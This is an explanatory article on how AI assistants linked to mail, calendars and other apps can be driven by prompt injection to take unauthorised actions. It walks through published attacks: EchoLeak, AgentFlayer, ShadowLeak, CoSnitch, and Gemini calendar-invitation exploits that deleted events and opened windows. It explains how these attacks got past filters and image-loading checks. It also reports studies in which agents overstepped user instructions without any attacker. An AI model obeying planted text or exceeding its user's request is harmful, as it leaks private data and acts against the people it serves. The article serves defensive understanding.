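# Unauthorised actions by AI assistants through connected apps and prompt injection

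## How AI assistants connect to other apps, and how prompt injection works

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini began as programs that answered typed questions. They can now also search mail, move meetings, share files and post messages in a user's other accounts. The user first links the outside service to the assistant. A linked service is called a connected app, though vendors also call it a connector, extension or integration. By July 2026 Claude's directory listed more than 950 of them, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and millions of people used them every day.

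An assistant with this kind of access can do things its user never asked for. Sometimes the model makes a mistake. In other cases, an outsider causes the action by writing instructions into something the assistant later reads, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. This technique is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into the linked service, because the assistant already has permission to use it.

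### From the first click to the first answer

A crude way to let an assistant see a user's Google Calendar is to give it the user's Google password. Third-party apps used to work this way. The app had to store the password and got access to everything the password protected. The user could cut off one app only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that replaced this practice, lists these faults among others.

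Under OAuth the assistant gets a token instead, which Hardt defines as "a string denoting a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". The user clicks "connect" in the assistant and signs in on a page run by Google, so the assistant never handles the password. Google then shows a consent screen with the permissions the assistant has requested. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token, usually with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the assistant exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. The recorded permission is called the grant. It can outlast the conversation by months, and switching off the connected app in a chat does not necessarily cancel the grant at Google.

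A grant's scope defines which data and which kinds of action it covers. Google's scopes for Calendar range from viewing the user's calendar settings to seeing, editing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user can access. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs. According to OpenAI's answers about Google data, the scopes ChatGPT requests include one that Google describes as viewing and editing events on all of the user's calendars. A user who only wants to ask about today's events therefore also gives ChatGPT permission to change events. OpenAI tells users in *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* that they may connect fewer Google apps, but must approve every permission requested for the ones they choose.

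The language model does not receive the token itself. According to the *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), OpenAI stores ChatGPT's long-lived credential for an app in encrypted form, makes a short-lived token from it when a call needs one, and discards that token almost immediately afterwards. Since no credential appears in a prompt, an attacker will have difficulty getting the model to reveal one. This is sensible but offers limited protection, because an attacker who can steer the model's requests can use the token without seeing it.

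Next, the assistant has to find out what it can do with the calendar. It often does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when they released the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, the assistant application is called the host. A program called a server offers the calendar's functions in a standard form, and is often just a wrapper around an interface the calendar service already had. Inside the host, a connector called a client handles communication with that one server.

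The host requests a list of tools from the server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. Anthropic's *Google Calendar*, the directory entry for the Claude connector, shows nine tools. Five look up calendars, events and free times, and the other four create, update and delete events and reply to invitations. A server may shorten the list to fit the scope of the caller's token, but the list will still include the editing tools if the token covers editing.

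The host gives this list to the model along with the user's question. If the question is about today's meetings, the model produces a tool call, a request written as text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its arguments (here the event-listing tool and today's date). The model cannot run the call itself, so the host software sends it to the server. Google checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request, then returns the events. The host adds them to the conversation, where the model reads them and either writes its answer or makes another call. A single question can lead to many calls.

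### The host decides whether a call runs

So a check can run between the model's request and its execution. MCP leaves that check to the host.

The server that receives a request is badly placed to check whether the user wanted it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. This is good for privacy, but it also means that a calendar server that receives a deletion request has no way to find out whether the user wanted the event deleted. The same document makes the host responsible for consent requirements and for what it calls user authorisation decisions.

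It is unclear how strictly the Model Context Protocol requires hosts to get the user's consent. In the protocol's overview, the maintainers write that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the overview gives "must" formal force only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The maintainers also concede that the protocol cannot enforce this principle. The formal wording, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is a recommendation that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call, and the protocol does not prescribe a particular way of asking. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) call this a deliberate delegation and conclude that all security guarantees then depend on how well the host interprets what the user intended.

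Hosts use this freedom differently, and a single product often has several approval settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks for approval before each action it takes on the user's behalf. In Auto mode, Claude can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. ChatGPT's settings range from always asking to allowing all actions, though the last is available only for some apps and accounts. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the setting determines only when ChatGPT asks before using access the app already has, so a stricter setting does not reduce that access.

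### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Most software keeps commands separate from data. A calendar program, for example, only displays an event's description, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, the tool list and the contents of every retrieved email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments, unrelated to OAuth tokens), and it continues that sequence. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything "gets glued together". He coined the term prompt injection in 2022 and named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

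The comparison with SQL injection is useful because programmers know how to stop that attack. A carelessly built website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types a piece of command language can get the database to execute it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database always treats the text as data, not as part of the command.

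Language models have no equivalent that always works. Developers add markers to the sequence to show where the user's words end and a retrieved document begins, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. OpenAI calls its version of this training Instruction Hierarchy. This training and labelling help, but the markers are themselves part of the sequence, and the model's response to them is a learned tendency that can fail on a phrasing nobody tried in training. Outputs also vary from run to run, so an attack that failed yesterday may succeed today. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem".

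An assistant that ignored every instruction not given by the user would be of little use, because its task is often to follow instructions found in content. A person who asks it to deal with the overnight email wants it to act on the requests in those emails, such as sending a file to a colleague who needs it or moving a meeting a client cannot make. The model therefore has to work out which instructions the user would endorse. OpenAI warns of a similar case in which a user asks an agent to respond to the night's messages, one of which comes from an attacker, and the agent ends up searching the mailbox for bank statements and sending them off. The company advises users to give narrow instructions, because a broad one such as "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for planted text to mislead the model.

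### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

People use "prompt injection" to mean several things. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions, for instance to make a shop's support bot reveal its hidden prompt. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker outside the conversation leaves text where an assistant will find it, and an innocent user's request leads the assistant to read it. OpenAI traces the term to the idea of a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model. Connected apps are exposed mainly to the indirect form because they fetch content that other people wrote.

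Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the rules its maker trained into it, such as a rule against explaining how to build a weapon. It is normally done by the user, who wants the result. Willison complains that many people now think "prompt injection" also means tricking a model directly into doing something embarrassing, when the term referred to mixing trusted and untrusted content.

The difference between jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection matters in practice because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not by itself protect it against indirect injection. Injected requests are usually mundane. A mail connector is meant to forward emails, for example, and a request to forward one may give no hint that it came from an attacker rather than the user. Attackers may borrow phrasing from jailbreaks for the text they plant, but the two attacks have different victims,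 and preventing them depends on different rules.

### The lethal trifecta

Not every assistant that reads untrusted text is equally dangerous. In June 2025 Willison proposed a simple test, which he called the lethal trifecta. An attacker can steal a user's data if the assistant combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
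- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Sending email meets the last condition, but so does loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click, since either can pass information to whoever runs the site. A single app can also provide all the capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code repositories, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. A calendar connector comes close to having the same capabilities, since it reads a private schedule, takes in invitations from strangers, and can add guests to an event.

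Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had shown to be vulnerable in this way since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. He worries that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers. One tool can then supply the private data and another a way to send it out, and no single vendor can fix the combination.

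Willison designed the test for data theft, and it works well for that, but it doesn't cover harmful writes. An assistant that follows an attacker's instructions to delete a folder, cancel a meeting or make a payment does damage without sending private data anywhere. The attacker needs only untrusted content and a tool that can change something. A user who removes one part of the trifecta, for example by blocking all outward communication, can therefore still lose every event in their calendar.

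### A summary of the day's meetings

A small example shows all the parts of a prompt injection attack. A user has linked a work calendar to an AI assistant and asks it to summarise the day's four meetings. Colleagues set up three of them, and the fourth is an invitation from someone outside the company. Its description contains an ordinary agenda, followed by a couple of sentences asking any AI assistant that reads them to rename the afternoon meeting. This example is deliberately low-stakes, but researchers have used real invitations to make Google's Gemini take more harmful actions.

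The model calls the tool that lists events, and the host runs the call, as the user would want. The descriptions of all four meetings enter the conversation. The model may then summarise the fourth meeting like the others, perhaps noting that the invitation contains an odd request, or it may produce a second call to the tool that updates events.

If it does, the call is technically in order, because the user connected the app, the token is valid, and the scope covers editing events on all calendars. Google will therefore make the change unless the host stops the call first. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, because it holds the user's authority while someone else directs it. Unless the host asked for approval or displayed the call, the user may not find out until they notice that the afternoon meeting has been renamed.

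## When an assistant's action counts as unauthorised

Google would accept the renamed meeting in the calendar example even though the user never asked for the change, so a valid token is not enough to make an action authorised. Security engineers worked out much of this problem long before language models existed, after an accident with a compiler.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

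Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on which language features people used to a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler permission to write to every file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

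Hardy finds it hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote debugging output wherever the customer asked was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the compiler received the extra permission. A list of forbidden names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to send output there. He traces the problem to the compiler having "authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's authority for the debugging output and the company's for the statistics, but no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

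An assistant with a connected calendar is in much the same position. The user's grant of access corresponds to the compiler's permission over its directory, and the planted text to the file name. An attacker with no direct access to the calendar names a target, and the assistant acts on it with authority the user gave for other purposes. But at Tymshare the person running the compiler caused the damage, while here the person running the assistant is the victim and the attacker is whoever wrote the email it read.

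Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over, and couldn't get the compiler to write there just by naming the file. Some AI agent designs borrow from this idea, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, found no framework that enforces it all the way from the user to the tool.

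It may also be impossible to fix a language model in the way a compiler can be fixed. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), because they do not separate commands from data. He therefore advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's invitation could then do only what the stranger could do.

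### When the violation happens

People often say that an injection "worked" when the model fell for it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) defines the violation so that it comes later. For a single tool call c, with its actual arguments:

Violation(c) = Execute(c) ∧ ¬Permitted(c)

A violation occurs when a call reaches the real tool and the user's request, together with the legitimate steps taken so far, did not permit it. The calendar assistant, for example, commits the violation when the update runs. If untrusted content induced the call, the violation is also a successful indirect prompt injection. A model has not done anything unauthorised if it only reads planted text, discusses it or plans to obey it, or if the host rejects its call.

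An investigator can apply this definition to a log of calls without guessing what happened inside the model. Other recent work uses nearly the same test. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) sets the goal that every executed call with side effects should match what the user's request authorises. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) distinguishes attempted calls from completed actions, and adds that injected text cannot redefine the request.

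The definition excludes blocked attempts, which are useful to know about. If a model obeyed planted text a hundred times and the host blocked every action, the definition would count no unauthorised actions, although the model's developers should be worried. Some researchers therefore count attempts instead. An "attack success rate" can measure either attempted or completed actions, and the two rates can be very different.

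The hardest part is deciding what the user has permitted, because users rarely supply every detail of a task. Someone who asks an assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice probably doesn't know the file's identifier, so the assistant has to get it from a search result. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* calls this runtime instantiation, meaning that the content fills in a detail of something the user already authorised. If the search result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, following it would be authority expansion, because the user authorised no such message. *MobileGrail* (2026), a study of safety checks for agents that operate phones, makes the same distinction. An agent may take a hotel's address from a booking confirmation to complete a calendar entry, but may not forward the itinerary to someone because of an instruction in the confirmation.

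So content may supply objects, identifiers and facts. It may not, by itself, add an operation, a recipient or a wider permission.

### Prompt injection as an authorisation bypass

Most early work treated prompt injection as a problem of hostile language, for which the natural remedy is a better filter. Surapani and colleagues argue that for assistants with tools it is better understood as a way around authorisation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

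1. Authority over a user's accounts starts with the user, within limits set by whoever operates the assistant. A stranger who sends the user an email has none.
2. A user who lets the assistant read an email has not thereby let it take orders from the email.
3. A model can nevertheless act on text that it was only supposed to read.
4. When it does, it acts with the user's standing authority, and the connected service receives a valid credential.
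5. The stranger has therefore got the user's authority exercised without anyone having granted it to them.

The premises about the stranger and the credential describe how grants work. Surapani and colleagues overstate the premise about models when they write that a model treats all text in its context as equally authoritative. They acknowledge in the same review that developers now train models to give retrieved text less weight. The argument still holds if a model obeys planted text only some of the time.

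If the argument is right, the damage an injection can do depends mainly on what the assistant has permission to do, much less on how clever the planted text is. Even a filter that stops nearly every injection may not be enough. Surapani and colleagues point out that a failure rate of a few per cent is tolerable for text quality but not for irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again. For example, if an attack gets through 2% of the time, fifty independent attempts have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

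Critics dispute the premise that reading is not obeying, since an assistant often has to act on what it reads. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email in which someone requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. What the assistant should do depends on whether the department head really approved the refund, not on whether the email contains an instruction. An assistant that ignored everything in the email would ignore genuine approvals too.

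Other researchers run into the same difficulty. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) considers a user who asks the assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The assistant has to act on untrusted text to do this. The paper says the deepest open problem in its area is the lack of any principled account of which such tasks can be made secure. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs the identifier of a code repository. The agent can check the identifier only against the repository itself, so a rule that treats the repository as untrusted makes the task impossible.

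Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn the objection into an impossibility argument. They consider two situations that look identical to the assistant. In one, the approval for a payment is genuine, and in the other, an attacker has forged it. Because the assistant cannot check which situation it is in, any policy must make it pay with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore pays the forger with probability p and turns away the honest claimant with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to one, so any policy that reduces one increases the other. Only better evidence can reduce both, such as a cryptographic proof of who sent the message, a check against the company's records or a question to the user. They concede that their theorem does not show how often such pairs occur, which depends on what a given assistant can verify.

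This objection is a good argument against the rule that content must never influence an action, but Surapani and colleagues don't need that rule. A user who asks the assistant to pay approved refunds has authorised payment on a condition. If the approval is forged, the condition wasn't met and the payment was unauthorised, whether or not the assistant could have known. The objection does show that an action can be unauthorised even if no check could have detected it at the time, so a host won't always determine correctly what is permitted.

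Models can also overstep without being deceived. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a tool for sending email and thousands of realistic work messages. When the user asked for a reply, the model sent one in over 97% of cases. When the user asked only for a summary, it still sent a reply in 54% of cases if the email falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to respond, and in 50% if the email made no such claim. The false claim made little difference because the model was already going beyond the user's request without it. A version trained to resist injections did worse, sending unrequested replies in 85% to 88% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B is an older model, and its developer instructions allowed it to act in some circumstances, so these rates may not carry over to current assistants.

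### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

If the decisive moment is when a call runs, someone has to decide beforehand whether this particular call may run. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that developers often decide something else. They decide which tools the model has available, which he calls capability gating. Per-call authorisation means deciding whether one specific call, with its actual arguments, is allowed. ("Capability" here just means having a tool, and has little to do with Hardy's capabilities, which pointed to one particular file.)

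For example, capability gating determines only whether a refund assistant has a refund tool. The software may also check the form of a call, such as whether the amount is a number and the account identifier is text. An attacker's account identifier would pass that check. Unless something also compares the identifier with the accounts that are supposed to receive money, the model has in effect authorised its own request.

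Mellafe Zuvic examined specific versions of the public source code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which links agents to the payments company Stripe. He looked for a check that applies fixed rules to a call's argument values after the model produces the call and before it takes effect, and that refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All three had capability gating by default, but none had this check.

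LangChain and LangGraph find the tool named in the model's output, usually check the form of the input, and run the tool. Developers can require a person to approve the call, but this is not the default. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the kinds of action available and use a Stripe key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer are in the model's output.

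How much the gap matters depends on how often models produce bad calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented injected requests as though the user's task required them. Twelve cheaper models, the kind companies might use for high-volume traffic, attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. These were all attempts in a sandbox, so none counts as a violation under the definition above.

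His proposed remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model of its own. Suppose that a shop's assistant reads an email and then proposes to pay £900 to an account named in it. ScopeGate would make five checks in order:

1. Scope. The payout tool must appear in the shop's policy. It does, so the call continues.
2. Authorisation. The account must be on a list that the shop has verified. The account in the email isn't, so ScopeGate refuses the call here. Had the call named a verified account, it would have continued.
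3. Money ceiling. The amount must be a proper number between zero and the shop's limit.
4. Idempotency. The call must come with a key that marks it as one particular transaction, so that a repeated call does not pay twice. The key has to come from the surrounding software, not from the model.
5. Default deny. ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every check, and treats any error along the way as a refusal.

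If a model could add accounts to the policy's verified list, an attacker would get the model to add one. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy comes from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stays fixed during a conversation.

In his demonstration, a scripted model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default path carried out the change on a mock payment system, while ScopeGate refused the identical call at the authorisation check. He then tried to get unauthorised calls past ScopeGate in 48 prepared ways, including altered names, wrong data types and strange amounts, and none succeeded. The same tests had earlier shown that a prototype let through a malformed amount, and he fixed the flaw. In a further test, another model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for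 each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones that ScopeGate allowed.

These results are encouraging but narrow. One researcher designed the gate, wrote the test cases and ran the tests, using mock payments throughout. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in its main control test, but a gate that wrongly blocked one call in ten would do the same about a third of the time. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability in the frameworks, whose designs leave this check to the developer, and he did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server. He studied building blocks for developers, so his findings do not show whether ChatGPT or Claude makes such checks.

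A more basic limit is that ScopeGate checks calls only against the operator's policy, not against the user's request. If planted text led the assistant to pay a verified supplier an amount below the ceiling, with a valid key, ScopeGate would allow it, even if the user had asked for no payment. Its zeros therefore show only that no call outside the operator's policy got through, and the definition of a violation is broader than that. To catch the other violations, a system has to derive permissions from each task, as some newer defences try to do.

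### Hard cases

If a user asks an assistant to deal with an email, and the email requests payment of an invoice, it may be unclear whether the user has authorised the payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) discusses a similar request, "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. It warns against inferring that an operation is authorised because it is technically available. Under *MobileGrail*'s stricter rule, a broad request to do what Ella says does not authorise a transfer to her account, but a request that explicitly allows a transfer to her up to a stated amount does.

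Anthropic follows a similar rule in Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check that can replace approval prompts treats anything the agent chooses on its own as "unauthorized until the user says otherwise". For example, a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server.

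By these standards the payment is unauthorised. The assistant may read the invoice, look up the supplier, draft a reply and ask whether to pay. This seems right, because the user can answer a needless question in a few seconds but may never recover a fraudulent payment.

The rule is hard to apply, however. In Anthropic's test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but had treated something the user said as broader consent than it was. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), so many people now rely on such judgements.

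A user could also tell the assistant to do whatever the email says. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes this case because the user has let the content determine the action. *MobileGrail* would still refuse a transfer. There is no agreement on whether such actions are authorised, and the definition does not settle the question because it takes the meaning of the user's request as given.

An honest mistake can count as an unauthorised action, because the formula for a violation does not require an attacker. If a user asks the assistant to cancel the three o'clock meeting and it cancels the four o'clock one, that action is unauthorised because the user had not permitted it. A badly worded reply that the user asked for is not unauthorised, since the assistant had permission to send it.

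Overstepping without an attacker seems to be common. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models, in several configurations, on 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The forbidden actions were left technically possible, and the agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). The overall rate is not an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The paired comparison is more informative, although more skilful attacks might change the result.

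The definition does not fully cover malicious apps that the user chose to connect. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* assumes that tool descriptions are honest and that the software running the tools does what it should. Surapani and colleagues do not, and their threats include a provider who misrepresents what a tool does. Suppose a user connects an app that converts documents, and its description includes an instruction for the model to fetch the user's recent emails as well. The user agreed only to document conversion, so fetching the emails is unauthorised, and the description is another piece of planted text. If instead the user asks for a document to be converted and the app's owner secretly keeps a copy, the assistant's call was authorised. The owner did wrong afterwards, where the host could not see it. If an agent had accepted the app's consent screen by itself, it would also be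 doubtful whether the connection was authorised.

An action can be unauthorised even if the user would have approved it if asked. Zhang and colleagues describe a user named Emily who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. Nothing important is missing, and Emily might well have agreed. They still count this as overstepping, because an agent must stay within its instructions whether or not harm follows. Conversely, *MobileGrail* counts a harassing message as unsafe even if the user dictated it.

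The definition lets the assistant fill in details, and a user who wants promotional emails deleted without further questions can say so in advance, so people can still delegate tasks without being asked about everything. If the assistant could instead act on its own prediction of what the user would say, an attacker could influence that prediction, for instance by planting a note that the user has already agreed. The assistant would then be acting on its own confidence rather than the user's consent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference may partly reflect which agents asked and which tasks prompted questions, because asking wasn't randomly assigned.

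## What injected text has made assistants do with connected apps

The agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests often overstepped with no attacker involved. Attackers plant text to make an assistant take a particular action, and since early 2025 researchers have repeatedly shown that this works on ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. In most of these cases, the user had connected an app for an ordinary purpose and left it connected.

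Many of the researchers work for security companies, several of which sell protection against such attacks, so their more dramatic language deserves some caution. The flaws themselves are well established, since in almost every case the assistant's maker confirmed the problem or changed the product in response.

### Reading private data and sending it out

Fetching private data is usually just the assistant's job, so the researchers have put most of their ingenuity into getting the data out.

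EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, is the best-known early example. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which can search an employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats without the employee having to connect them. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how his group at Aim Security found the flaw. An attacker only had to send the employee an email, from any address. The email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as possibly relevant. The instructions in the email then led Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the answer so that displaying the answer sent the information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

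*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three Microsoft safeguards that the attack on Copilot had to get past: a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that limited which sites the Copilot page could contact. Each safeguard stopped the obvious version of the attack but missed a less obvious one. As far as Ravia knew, company administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

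Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted input gets a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. An outside email sender has no right to read internal files, but Copilot does, and it read them for the sender. EchoLeak fits the previous section's definition of a violation less well, because the data left through Copilot's answer rather than a separate tool call. A host that checked only tool calls would have had little reason to refuse, since Copilot was searching for material and replying to an employee's question.

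Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in real use. On the day it became public, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim that fits the record better: earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or could extract only limited kinds of data.

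Two attacks on ChatGPT from the same year did use connected apps. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the user uploaded a document for ChatGPT to summarise. Hidden text in the document made ChatGPT search the user's connected Google Drive for API keys (codes that let one program log in to another) and leak them when the answer appeared on screen. OpenAI's existing check against loading images from unsafe addresses blocked the first attempt, but the researchers then found an address that the check accepted. According to TechSpot, OpenAI introduced mitigations after the researchers reported the attack. Andy Wen, a security director at Google Workspace, said that the attack was not specific to Google's platform. That seems right, since the Drive search was properly authorised and the fault lay in ChatGPT following the hidden text.

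Zenity Labs calls this a "0click" attack, although the user has to upload the file. Radware, another security company, uses "one-click" for much the same situation. Neither label is wrong, but anyone who takes "zero-click" to mean that the victim does nothing will overestimate some of these attacks, since even EchoLeak needed the employee to ask Copilot something.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* used ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which reads sources for five to thirty minutes before writing a report. In the demonstration, the user had connected Gmail, allowed web browsing, and asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. The mailbox contained a genuine message with the employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker. ChatGPT read both and used its browsing tool to send the name and address to the attacker's server, without asking the user or showing anything on screen.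 The violation is easy to identify here because the user had never asked ChatGPT to send this personal data.

The request also came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network would have seen nothing unusual. In EchoLeak and AgentFlayer, by contrast, the data left through the user's browser, where a browser policy or company filter might have stopped it.

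Radware reports that the final version of the email worked every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. In earlier versions, ChatGPT recognised a plain request to send out personal data as malicious and refused it, and it also refused when the researchers presented the request as the user's own wish. The researchers kept revising the email and had partial success before reaching the final version. A model that refuses the first few attempts may therefore still be vulnerable to a more persistent attacker. Radware expected the attack to work through other connected sources, such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub. This is plausible because Deep Research reads text from all of them, but the demonstration covered only Gmail.

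Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar leak in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. When a signed-in user clicked the attacker's link, Copilot opened and immediately ran a request that the attacker had written. It could then use any apps the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive, and search the user's past chats. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. In another, it found the address of the last person to email the user and sent it to an outside server. The request ran to the end even if the user closed the page immediately.

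In this part of CoSnitch, Copilot received the attacker's text where the user's own request belongs. This was not indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, where the assistant finds the text in an email or a web page. Training a model to distrust retrieved content would therefore not have helped. Varonis points out that neither Gmail nor OAuth was at fault. The user had authorised Copilot to read the mail, and Microsoft's system treated any request to do so as coming from the user.

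Varonis describes CoSnitch as a threat to enterprises, but the affected product was the personal version. Employees may still keep work material in personal accounts. Varonis also says it found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise in the same year, called SearchLeak, that likewise needed only one click on a link.

### Deleting events and opening windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that planted text could make Google's Gemini change things as well as leak them. An attacker sent a calendar invitation or an email, or shared a document, with instructions in its title or subject line. The instructions took effect when the user later asked Gemini about their events, messages or files. The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios across Gemini's web version, its phone app and Google Assistant, and sorted them into five classes:

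- **Short-term context poisoning.** The planted text changes how Gemini behaves for the rest of a conversation. Gemini might abuse the user, for example, or recommend an investment chosen by the attacker.
- **Long-term memory poisoning.** The planted text gets into the information that Gemini saves for future conversations. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had demonstrated this earlier, and the study includes it for completeness.
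- **Tool misuse.** Gemini reads the text in one app and misuses a tool belonging to the same app. In the demonstration, an invitation led Gemini to delete another event from the user's calendar.
- **Automatic agent invocation.** Gemini reads the text in one app and acts through a different one. An invitation in Google Calendar led Gemini to open the windows in an apartment, turn on the boiler and control the lights, all through Google Home.
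- **Automatic app invocation.** Gemini opens other apps on the user's phone. It started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and opened a web page that revealed where they were. This class worked only on Android.

The most worrying scenarios are those that crossed from one app to another. Strangers can usually send calendar invitations, so when Gemini has access to both a user's calendar and their smart windows, a stranger may be able to control the windows too. A user who thinks of the two apps separately might see little risk in letting Gemini read the calendar. Each app's permission limits what Gemini can do in that app, but not where its instructions come from.

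In several scenarios, Gemini acted only later in the conversation, after the user had sent an ordinary reply. If a window in the user's home opened at that point, the user would have had trouble tracing it to an invitation.

Google described the scenarios as theoretical, although the researchers had demonstrated them on its live products and sent it videos. It still treated the report as urgent. Google's statement, which Nassi and colleagues reproduce, lists wider use of confirmations before sensitive actions, better detection of suspicious links, and a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. Google ran these tests itself, and they are better evidence about the reported attacks than about new ones.

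In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported that an attacker could make Gemini create a calendar event that leaked details of a user's private meetings. The attacker again sent a calendar invitation, this time with instructions in the description. When the user asked Gemini whether they were free on a certain day, Gemini summarised that day's meetings, including private ones, and wrote the summary into a new event. It told the user only that the time was free. Miggo says that under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

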